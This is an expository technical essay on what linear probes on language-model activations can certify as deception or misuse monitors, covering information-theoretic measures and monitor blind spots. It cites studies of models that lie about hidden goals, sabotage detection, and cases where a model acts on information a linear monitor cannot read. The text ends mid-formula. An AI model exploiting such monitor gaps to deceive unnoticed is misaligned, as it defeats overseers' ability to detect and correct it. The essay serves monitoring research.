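# Present or usable: what a probe on a model's activations can certify

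## What a probe is and which claims it is used to certify

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or harmful intent, from the internal state of a neural network. In AI safety, the network is nearly always a large language model, a program that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The model processes the text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as input. These vectors are the model's activations. Training determines how the model computes these numbers, and no engineer assigns a meaning to any of them. Researchers train a probe to test whether they can still read a particular property from them.

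Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name, as thermometers for taking readings at many layers of an image-recognition network at once. Researchers then spent some years probing language models for grammar and word meaning. In a 2022 critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov objected, among other things, that a good score does not show whether the model uses the information. Probes have since been used as monitors, systems that watch a model in use and raise a flag. An early step was Anthropic's "defection probes", which predicted when models with a deliberately planted hidden goal would act on it.

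### Training and scoring a probe

Training starts from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe a version plain enough to serve as the standard recipe. For one of their tasks they took text passages that experts had marked as harassment or not, ran each passage through a version of ChatGPT-4o, and saved the activations at several evenly spaced layers. In the simplest variant the activations of the last token stand for the whole passage. They put 20% of the passages aside as a test set and fitted a logistic regression to the rest, which means choosing the weights w and the constant b in

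p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so that p, the probability of "harassment", comes out high for the harassing passages and low for the others. Here h is the vector of activations, and w holds one weight for each number in it. The language model stays frozen throughout: fitting changes w and b and nothing inside the model.

The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted activations. Its accuracy therefore depends mostly on what the model has computed. A bigger probe could compute the answer itself or memorise it. Researchers measure this danger with control tasks, which have random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. Linear probes are also easy to fit. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

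A probe needs to be tested on held-out examples because, with several thousand weights and a couple of thousand training examples, it can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets also make the test score unreliable, so Tillman and Mossing, whose task had several answers to each question, kept all the answers to a question in the same set. Choosing the best of forty layers by test score inflates that score, so a careful team chooses the layer using a third set of examples.

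The harassment test set, with 149 harassing passages and 373 others, shows why one score is rarely enough. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, and a probe that labels every passage non-harassing reaches 71%. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test set contains 149 × 373 = 55,577 pairs of one harassing and one non-harassing passage. An AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the harassing passage scores higher in about 52,800 of them.

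Log loss also takes account of how confident the probe is. The loss on each example is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5, and 3.3 bits for 0.1. A predictor that uses only the proportion of harassing passages, and so gives every passage a probability of 28.5%, has an average loss of 0.86 bits per passage. A probe with an average loss of 0.30 bits has removed 0.56 bits of uncertainty. This difference is the basis of V-information, a measure of how much information a given kind of probe can use. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the order of the scores, and hence the AUROC, unchanged, but greatly increases the log loss on every confident mistake.

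### Why safety teams want probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads everything the first one reads or writes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% overhead. A linear probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed, and they put its overhead at 0.1%. This figure is illustrative, because the true value depends on confidential details of the model. Their probes detected dangerous requests about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

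Probes may also reveal what the text does not. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one had learned the goal in training, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. A reader of the transcripts alone could not tell which was which, but a probe on the activations separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The advantage shrinks when the text does reveal the behaviour. On a set of agent tasks involving sabotage, the best probe reached 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions without its reasoning.

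AI companies have quickly adopted the idea. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that screen for cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier and reports a hundredfold reduction in computation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a language model. The decision to block combines the outputs of the language model and the probe. In the newest proposal, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that scores every token for signs of misuse while the model is still writing.

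### Four claims behind one score

An AUROC describes one classifier's performance on one set of test examples, but people who report it usually want to claim more. Belinkov found that researchers treated good scores as evidence of the quality of a model's activations, of the readability or extractability of the information in them, and sometimes of how the model does its job, often without defining these terms. They took low scores to mean that the property was absent, or present but unusable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what one may conclude from the presence of information in a network.

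Suppose a company runs an assistant that handles refund requests. Its safety team collects 2,000 transcripts. In half of them, the assistant ends by telling the customer something that contradicts a record earlier in the transcript. The team averages the activations at layer 20 of 40 over the tokens of each transcript, fits a logistic regression to 1,600 transcripts and tests it on the other 400, half of them false and half honest. The AUROC is 0.95. The team calls the classifier a deception probe, and could use the result to certify any of the following claims.

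| Claim | What it means for the refund assistant | Negative form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence | The activations at layer 20 carry information about whether the reply is false | They carry no such information |
| 2. Extraction | A named monitor, this logistic regression on layer 20, can tell false replies from honest ones | It cannot tell them apart |
| 3. Use | The assistant's replies depend on what the probe reads | The replies would be the same without it |
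| 4. Prediction | A high score on a live conversation means that the assistant is probably deceiving the customer | A low score means that it is probably not |

The test result directly supports the claims about presence and extraction, at least for transcripts like those in the test set. It provides no evidence about use, and it supports the claim about prediction only to the extent that live conversations resemble the test transcripts.

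The team could have certified presence before training anything, because the label follows from the text of the transcript and the model's first layers still hold that text more or less intact. The model computes layer 20 from layer 2, and by the data processing inequality, no computation can increase the information its input carries about a label. Layer 2, taken over all tokens, therefore has at least as much information about false replies as layer 20. Yet the same logistic regression, trained on layer 2, might well score 0.55, in which case extraction would fail at that layer even though presence holds.

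Alain and Bengio illustrate the gap between present and usable information by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Alain and Bengio also measured this gap in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. A linear probe mislabelled 99% of images when it read the raw input and 31% when it read the last block of layers, although the last block cannot contain any information about the image that the input lacks.

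Now suppose the refund company's engineers run an intervention. While the assistant is writing, they remove from layer 20 the component that the probe reads, and the assistant makes false statements exactly as often as before. Extraction still holds, since the probe reads the mismatch between record and reply as well as ever, but the replies did not depend on that component. The model may register the mismatch only because it keeps track of everything in the text. Belinkov describes a similar result from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

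Suppose instead that the intervention stops the false statements. The team has then shown that the model uses what the probe detects, but it may still be wrong about how the probe will perform in deployment. In simplified numbers, let the probe's score, w·h + b, be +5 on each token of a false statement and −1 on every other token. A 400-token test transcript containing a 40-token false statement averages −0.4, an honest one averages −1, and a threshold at −0.7 separates them. A live conversation may run to 50,000 tokens. The same falsehood, produced in the same way, then gives an average of −0.995, which is in practice indistinguishable from the honest average. Kramár and colleagues at Google found that probes they had trained on short inputs failed on long ones for this reason. One of their remedies was a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

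The four claims do not each depend on the one before, however. In the case where removing the component changed nothing, the probe could still flag false replies correctly as long as the by-product it detects keeps occurring with them. A monitor can work with only extraction and prediction established, but they give no reason to expect that the by-product will still be there after the next round of training.

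### "There is no deception here"

Negative claims are harder to support than positive ones. One successful probe shows that information is present and that someone can extract it, but one unsuccessful probe shows only that this probe, with this training data, failed. A team that scored 0.55 at layer 2 and certified that the layer "contains no information about deception" would be wrong.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on contexts in which the model answered compliantly could score below chance in deceptive contexts, even though the correct answer was still linearly recoverable from the activations. The low scores therefore did not show that the truth had disappeared. They probably arose because the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same in compliant contexts, so a probe can learn to track either. On a two-way question under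 deception, the two answers are opposites, and a probe that has learned to track the answer the model is supposed to give is reliably wrong. The paper describes its result as "a claim about decodability, not about belief or use".

It is similarly hard to show that a model does not use some information. If removing one component changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere and rely on it there.

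In daily monitoring the negative form of prediction matters most, because nearly all conversations end without a flag and the operator would like to treat them as safe. Length is one reason for doubt, as with the 50,000-token conversation. Another is that "deception" covers more than a given probe is trained to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly exclude statements that are misleading but true. The refund probe is narrower, since it was trained only on contradictions of a written record. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that matching probes to specific types of deception could improve on a baseline probe by 0.108 in AUROC, while a single universal probe gained only 0.032. They advise organisations to define which threats they are worried about before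 choosing a probe. If the refund assistant learns to mislead customers by quoting the correct rule and omitting the exception that applies to them, a low score on the company's probe is no evidence that it isn't doing so.

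## Information that is present and information that can be used

Presence is the weakest of the four claims, and information theory gives it an exact meaning. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a label before anyone looks at the activations. For a label Y with possible values y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

This is the average log loss of a predictor that uses only the proportion of each label, such as the 0.86 bits for the harassment test set. A label that applies to half of the cases has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average log loss that remains for a reader with unlimited computation, who sees the activations X and knows the correct probability of each label for any activations. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that this reader gets from the activations:

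I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

### From log loss to mutual information

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for vectors of several thousand numbers. A probe offers its own probability q in place of the correct probability p. Its log loss on an example is −log₂ q, which equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q). Averaged over all examples, −log₂ p gives H(Y | X), and log₂(p/q) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. That divergence is never negative. The probe's average loss is therefore at least H(Y | X), and

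I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − average log loss.

The harassment probe with a loss of 0.30 bits thus shows that the activations carry at least 0.56 bits of information about the label. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) with this split of the loss into label entropy, mutual information and the probe's own error.

A probe can classify replies well and still greatly understate the information in the activations if its confidence is wrong. Suppose that activations come in only two states, equally common, and that 90% of replies are false in one state and 10% in the other. The conditional entropy is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 certifies the full 0.53 bits. An underconfident probe that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.64 bits and certifies only 0.36. An overconfident probe that outputs 0.999 and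 0.001 has a loss of almost 1 bit and certifies almost no information. All three have the same accuracy and AUROC. Before reporting bits, a team should correct its probe's confidence on a separate set of examples.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations. When a probe's loss is high, the activations may lack the missing information, or the probe may fail to extract it. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distribution, any lower bound guaranteed from N samples will almost always be below 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). For 400 test transcripts, that limit is about 17 nats, or 24 bits. It matters for certifying that activations hold hundreds of bits about a document, but not for an ordinary probe of a yes/no label, which carries at most 1 bit.

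### The most accurate probe, and the triviality of presence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this bound to argue against the preference for simple probes that was common at the time. Researchers feared that a complex probe would learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues rejected that distinction. If probing means estimating mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest bound. For each estimate, they therefore trained 50 neural networks of varying depth and size and kept the one that did best on validation data.

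A large probe can show that information is present in a model's activations. Suppose such a probe finds the record and the reply in the refund assistant's activations and compares them itself. The assistant may never have made that comparison, but the probe could not have succeeded unless the activations held both the record and the reply.

Under the same definition, however, we can determine whether information is present without training a probe. The activations X are a function of the input text S, so the data processing inequality gives I(S; Y) ≥ I(X; Y) for a label Y. If no two texts produce the same activations, the text can in principle be recovered from the activations, so I(X; Y) ≥ I(S; Y) and the two are equal. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, an early language model from Google, but nothing in the proof depends on BERT or on the label.

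A model adds no information about whether the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, even if it has learned geography. This is because mutual information is defined for a reader who already knows the correct probability of "true" for every sentence, and who therefore doesn't need the model's knowledge. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, accepts the same consequence for present-day language models and instead gives probing the aim of finding out how a model organises and uses information already in its input.

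The argument from the data processing inequality assumes a single fixed model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared identical denials from two models, the label depended on which model wrote the text, and only the activations could reveal that. A certificate that rests on this argument should therefore state which model it covers.

The most important assumption is that no two texts produce the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues call it mild because there are far more possible vectors than texts, and they ignore the finite precision of computers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of it for the type of network behind most current language models. They show that two texts share a last-token activation vector only for exceptional settings of the weights, and that gradient descent from a random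 initialisation has zero probability of reaching one. They also tested six models on 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than one millionth apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, is based on the proof and recovers a prompt from the model's activations. The activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until the activations match, then moves to the second token, and so on. Given the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

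Rounding limits the result slightly. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models that found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also came closer together as the context grew longer. The theorem does not cover the further step of averaging over tokens, as the refund team does.

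Even with these exceptions, the presence of information is nearly trivial. If the text of a transcript determines whether the reply is false, the activations hold that information. They also hold whether the transcript contains an even number of vowels. Certifying that either is present therefore gives no reason to think that the model has computed it. A certificate that such information is absent is worse, because it is almost provably false.

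Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe teaches us about language and nothing about the activations, and that researchers should define and measure ease of extraction instead. Their experiments show why. They predicted the part of speech of words in eleven languages, once from BERT's activations and once from fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word and ignore the sentence. Since BERT's activations determine the word, they must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. In English, the loss was lower with BERT, as expected, at 0.23 bits against 0.39 for fastText. In Turkish, it was higher with BERT, at 0.36 bits against 0.23, and BERT had no measured advantage in six of the eleven languages. The theorem still held in Turkish, but the probes could not extract all of that information with the training data available. Pimentel and colleagues also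 note that the number of layers in a probe does not measure how difficult extraction is, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition by replacing the reader with unlimited computation. Their reader may use only predictors from a stated set V, the predictive family. For a probe this is the probe family, such as all logistic regressions on layer 20. Each predictor f takes in either the activations x or nothing at all, written ∅, and returns a probability for every label. The family's uncertainty with and without the activations is

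H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[∅](y).

Here "inf" is the lowest value that members of the family reach or come arbitrarily close to. The first quantity is the conditional V-entropy, the loss of the best probe in the family. V-information is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output certain probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for any input, or none. Logistic regression qualifies, because setting every weight to zero leaves only the constant b, which can produce any fixed probability. A single probe with frozen weights does not qualify. If it had a loss of 1.3 bits on new transcripts and a constant guess had a loss of 1 bit, its "information"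 would be −0.3 bits. Under optional ignorance, V always contains predictors that don't use the activations, so V-information is never negative. It is zero when the activations and the label are independent.

If V contains every possible predictor, it includes one that outputs the correct probabilities, so the extra loss disappears and V-information equals mutual information. A smaller family's V-information is at most the mutual information, provided the family can still output the label's overall proportions. Enlarging such a family never lowers its V-information. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) similarly conclude that two networks' activations may differ for a restricted family of predictors but be equivalent for a more capable one.

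The arrow in the notation shows that usable information depends on direction, unlike mutual information, which is the same both ways. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. For a family of fast algorithms, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about them. A monitor predicts the label from the activations, so it needs only that direction.

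V-information also departs from the data processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage. Their example is messages encrypted with RSA, a public-key cipher. The encrypted messages and the plain text have the same mutual information with a label such as the topic, because anyone with unlimited computation can turn one form into the other. But for a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted messages carry almost no V-information about the label, while the plain text carries plenty. Decryption therefore creates nearly all of the usable information without changing the mutual information. A language model's layers can do something similar, which would explain why the refund team's logistic regression performs so much better on layer 20 than on layer 2.

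Computation can also destroy usable information. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) points out that reversibly scrambling the activations preserves mutual information but destroys V-information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. If secure generators exist, a million-bit sequence that one produces from a 256-bit seed has at most 256 bits of entropy, but any reader with realistic computing power has nearly a million bits of uncertainty about it.

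Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference on short videos of two digits that move by fixed rules. Each frame determines the others, so mutual information is the same for every pair of frames and cannot be used to recover their order. When they used an image-predicting network as the predictive family, V-information was higher for frames close together in time, and they could recover the order of frames up to about eight steps apart. The estimates became erratic at longer distances, where the network tended to overfit.

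### A contradiction that a linear probe cannot read

Each quantity can be calculated exactly in a small example where the refund assistant's activations hold only two bits, a and b. Bit a is 1 if the customer's record allows a refund, and b is 1 if the reply grants one. The bits are independent fair coin tosses. The label is 1 when the reply contradicts the record, which happens when exactly one of the bits is 1, so the label is a XOR b.

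The label is 1 in two of the four equally likely cases, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The two bits together determine the label, so H(Y | X) is 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no label.

Now let V be the set of logistic regressions on a and b. Each computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs 1 / (1 + e^−s) as the probability of a contradiction. The table compares one of these regressions with a probe that may also use the product ab.

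| a | b | Label | Linear score 2a + 2b − 1 | Loss (bits) | Score with product 10a + 10b − 20ab − 5 | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.45 | −5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.40 | −5 | 0.01 |

The linear probe gets three cases right and the fourth badly wrong. Its average loss is (3 × 0.45 + 4.40) / 4 = 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1-bit loss from always guessing 0.5.

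No other choice of weights does better than the constant guess. Write ℓ(s) = log₂(1 + e^s) for the loss when the label is 0. When the label is 1, the loss is ℓ(−s). With subscripts for the values of a and b, the average loss is

¼ [ℓ(s₀₀) + ℓ(s₁₁) + ℓ(−s₀₁) + ℓ(−s₁₀)].

The curve ℓ bends upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average of the inputs. That average is

¼ [c + (w₁ + w₂ + c) − (w₂ + c) − (w₁ + c)] = 0,

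whatever the weights are. The loss is therefore at least ℓ(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and zero weights achieve it. So H_V(Y | X) = 1, H_V(Y) = 1, and the linear family gets 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Adding the product term gives a larger family, with s = w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + c. Because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, the weights 2k, 2k and −4k with the constant −k give a score of k for every contradiction and −k otherwise. The loss is log₂(1 + e^−k) in all four rows, which is 0.18 bits for k = 2, 0.01 for k = 5, and less than 0.0001 for k = 10. It approaches zero without reaching it, which is why the definition needs "inf" instead of a minimum. The larger family therefore has H_V(Y | X) = 0, and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

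The network could compute the product ab for the probe. Neural networks commonly contain units that output a sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, and one such unit, applied to a + b − 1, gives ab. If a later layer stores ab beside a and b, the linear family can extract the full 1 bit there. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after this step.

Accuracy can mislead here, because the linear probe in the table labels 75% of cases correctly, well above the 50% of a constant guess, even though the linear V-information is zero. The probe's AUROC is 0.5, because each contradiction scores above the case (0, 0) and below the case (1, 1). V-information measures probabilities under log loss, so a team that reports both V-information and accuracy should expect them to disagree at times.

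Marks observed in 2024 that the XOR of two features is often linearly readable in real models. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation based on a toy network in which both a feature and its XOR with another feature can be read linearly. Reading the XOR needs weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for the single feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which favours the single feature. The zero in the worked example therefore applies to activations that hold only a and b, and a team cannot assume it for a model with thousands of other units.

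### How much data an estimate needs

Everything so far assumed that the true distribution of activations and labels was available. A team has only a sample, and computes the empirical V-information by fitting the best constant and the best probe to that sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the result cannot stray too far from the truth if the family is not too flexible. If every log probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error on N examples is at most

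4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples and typically shrinks like 1/√N. This guarantee is the formal advantage over mutual information, which uses the unrestricted family. That family can fit any noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. Xu and colleagues work it out for linear predictors of a numerical label with Gaussian errors. Let the activations have length at most k_x, let the label have length at most k_y, and set M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π. Their bound on the error is

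M / √(4N) × (1 + 4 √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 10,000 examples, both lengths at most 1 and δ = 0.05, M is 5.84 and the error is at most 5.84/200 × 10.79, or about 0.31 nats, with probability at least 0.90. (Inserting the paper's bound on R into the general theorem gives a 4 where the printed formula has a 1, which raises the figure to 0.40.) The V-information in this setting cannot exceed 0.5 nats, so an error of 0.31 covers most of the possible range. Reducing the bound to 0.05 nats would take about 400,000 examples. If the activations have length 10 instead of 1, the bound for 10,000 examples rises to 6.6 nats, which is useless because it is far above the 0.5 maximum.

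Estimates are usually much more accurate than the worst case. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, V-information with a Gaussian family recovered the correct tree of dependencies between ten-dimensional variables from about 100 samples. But good performance in a simulation doesn't guarantee that an estimate used in a certificate will be accurate.

A team that needs only a lower bound can get a useful guarantee by testing one finished probe on fresh examples. Let V be the logistic regressions whose probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, so that the loss on any example is at most 6.64 bits. The true average loss of any member of V is at least H_V(Y | X), so subtracting that loss from H_V(Y) gives a lower bound on V-information. Suppose the refund probe belongs to V and has an average loss of 0.40 bits on the 400 test transcripts. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average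 of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value, implies with 95% confidence that the true loss is at most 0.81 bits. The team can therefore certify 0.19 bits of V-information, although its measured estimate is 0.60. With 10,000 test transcripts and the same average loss, the margin added to the measured loss shrinks from 0.41 to 0.08 bits, and the certified amount rises to 0.52.

V-information leaves out one part of ease of extraction, the number of labelled examples a probe needs to predict well. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include it by measuring how much the activations improve a learner's predictions after a given number of examples. As the data grows without limit, this quantity converges to the V-information of the learner's family. With very little data, it can be negative, as when learners given BERT's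 activations overfitted and predicted worse than a simple guess from label frequencies. A team with thirty confirmed cases of sabotage may have this problem, even if a linear probe trained on a million cases would be excellent. Codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, directly reflects how many examples the probe needs.

### What each quantity can certify

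Mutual information supports only the claim of presence, not the other three. A probe's test loss reliably below the label's entropy establishes presence. If the text determines the label, no probe is needed, because different texts produce different activations. To certify absence, a team would have to show that the input carries no information about the label. For a fixed model, the data processing inequality then guarantees that the activations carry none either. Few labels of interest to a safety team would meet that condition, though the result of a coin tossed after the conversation would.

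V-information supports the claim that a stated family of probes can extract information about the label from a stated layer, on transcripts like those in the test. It also implies that the information is present, because V-information never exceeds the mutual information if the family can output the label's proportions. But V-information describes the best probe in the family, and training may have found a worse one, so a company that deploys a particular logistic regression should certify that probe's own test loss.

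If a family of probes extracts no information about a property, that shows only that no probe in that family can extract it. Xu and colleagues tested this on methods that remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a network's features. On three datasets, when the kind of network used in training could not recover the attribute from the features, other kinds could generally recover more of it. If a linear family extracts zero bits about deception from a layer, a team may certify that linear probes of that layer cannot detect it, but a slightly larger family might still extract the full bit, as with the product term.

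Neither quantity supports the claim that a model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) takes it as settled that probing measures whether information is available but does not establish its causal role. *Represented but Ignored* examines audio-language models that fail to use prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. A model might hold prosody in a form that its own linear output layer cannot read, or in a readable form that it still does not use. Linear V-information helps to tell these cases apart, but it can be high even when the model does not use prosody at all. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between available and used information by dividing the information that a model's answers carry about the truth by the information that its activations carry. If the activations carry 1 bit and the answers carry 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 and most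 of the information has gone unused. Even a ratio near one would not show that the answer depends on the component that a given probe reads.

Both quantities are averages over one mix of cases, which is a defect for the claim of prediction. Half the replies in the refund team's test set are false, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If one live conversation in a thousand contains a false reply, the entropy falls to 0.011 bits per conversation, and V-information cannot exceed that, even with a perfect probe. The 0.60 bits measured on the test set therefore cannot carry over to live traffic. The team would have to measure again on the mix of conversations the monitor will run on.

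## Choosing whose ability to read counts, and reading a null result

V-information depends on both the activations and the probe family, so a figure such as 0.60 bits can't be interpreted unless the certificate states the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, show how much two readers of the same text can differ. They measured how much usable information over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, held about whether an AI agent would select the product. For a fine-tuned language model, usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. Their study with human readers found little or no change.

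A team can use the same framework to compare two families on the same activations and labels, or two layers under the same family. If the team moves from layer 20 to layer 30 and also switches from logistic regression to a small neural network, it cannot tell which change raised the score.

### What the monitor can read and what the model can use

For a safety team, the relevant readers are the monitor and the model itself. The monitor's family contains the probes the company could deploy. At the refund company, these are logistic regressions on layer 20, averaged over the tokens of a transcript. The family's definition includes the layer and the averaging as well as the classifier, because changing any of them changes what the monitor can extract.

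The model's family contains what layers 21 to 40 and the output layer can compute from layer 20. With their present weights, these layers compute one fixed function, which may discard information that a probe reads easily. If retrained, they could learn to compute almost anything that a logistic regression computes, and the model's family would then include the monitor's. A certificate about the model as deployed should use the present weights, but if outsiders can download and fine-tune the model, it should use the larger family.

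In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose training a probe with exactly the same architecture as a model component to estimate what that component could extract. They applied this to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and tested how well such a head could recover a sentence's syntax tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. Their probe extracted 28.0 of those bits from layer 7 of BERT, while a more restricted probe, of a kind common in earlier work, extracted only 23. But none of BERT's own trained heads computed anything that strongly resembled a syntax tree. The 28.0 bits therefore measure what a head could extract if trained to do so, and whether BERT uses that information remains open.

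The table applies the distinction to the refund assistant, taking the model's later layers with their present weights.

| | The model's later layers can use it | The model's later layers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can use it | Layer 20 marks a contradiction along one direction, and later layers can respond to it. The monitor sees information on which the model could act. | Layer 20 marks a contradiction, but later layers discard the mark. The monitor can catch errors that the model does not correct, but a high score is no evidence of intent. |
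| The monitor cannot use it | Layer 20 stores the record and the reply as separate bits, and a later layer compares them. The model can act on the contradiction while a linear monitor stays silent. This is the most dangerous case. | A customer pastes in an encrypted message. The activations determine what it says, but neither reader can decrypt it. It poses little threat until someone gives the model a decryption tool. |

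*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a likely case for the upper right cell. A linear probe on layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points, which is misleading because a detection rate depends on a threshold and an AUROC does not. The comparison is easier in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, where a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong.

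A gap between probe and answer can also have a less interesting cause. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered YES whenever it had to judge whether a conclusion was valid, which gave it an accuracy of exactly 50%. A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. It would be easy to conclude that the model was hiding what it knew. But the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO already had an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe. The model simply gave YES the higher score every time, by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Let m be that margin, and let the model's family contain every predictor of the form

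p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αm + β)).

The constant β can correct the bias towards YES, and setting α = 0 gives a constant guess, as optional ignorance requires. Under this definition, the information is usable at the model's output, and the case belongs in the upper left cell.

A comparison between two sources of information also depends on the form in which each holds it. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examines a network that generates human movement. A linear probe on the network's last layer predicted the balance of the finished movement better than a calculation from the network's own running estimate did. This may only be because a linear probe can read the information from the layer, while reading it from the estimate takes a nonlinear probe. A fair comparison would use the same range of probes on both.

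The lower left cell also has examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. Across 72 combinations of model and task, applying the model's output layer directly to the activations recovered the relevant information in 61. One needed a learned linear correction, and five needed a small neural network. In the last five, every decoder tested failed, although the function vectors still steered the model. A richer decoder might succeed there, but a company using any of the decoders tested would not have detected the information.

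### Measuring the gap between two readers

Log loss suits probes that output probabilities. It suits comparisons between whole language models less well, because their log probabilities depend on style and are hard to compare, and an overseer usually cares about accuracy or recall. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore replace log loss with a utility. A decoder d sees an input x, and may also see a signal z. It returns a response c and earns utility u(y, c) if the truth is y. The best average utility that a family V can reach is

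U_V(Y | X) = sup over d in V of the average of u(y, d[x])

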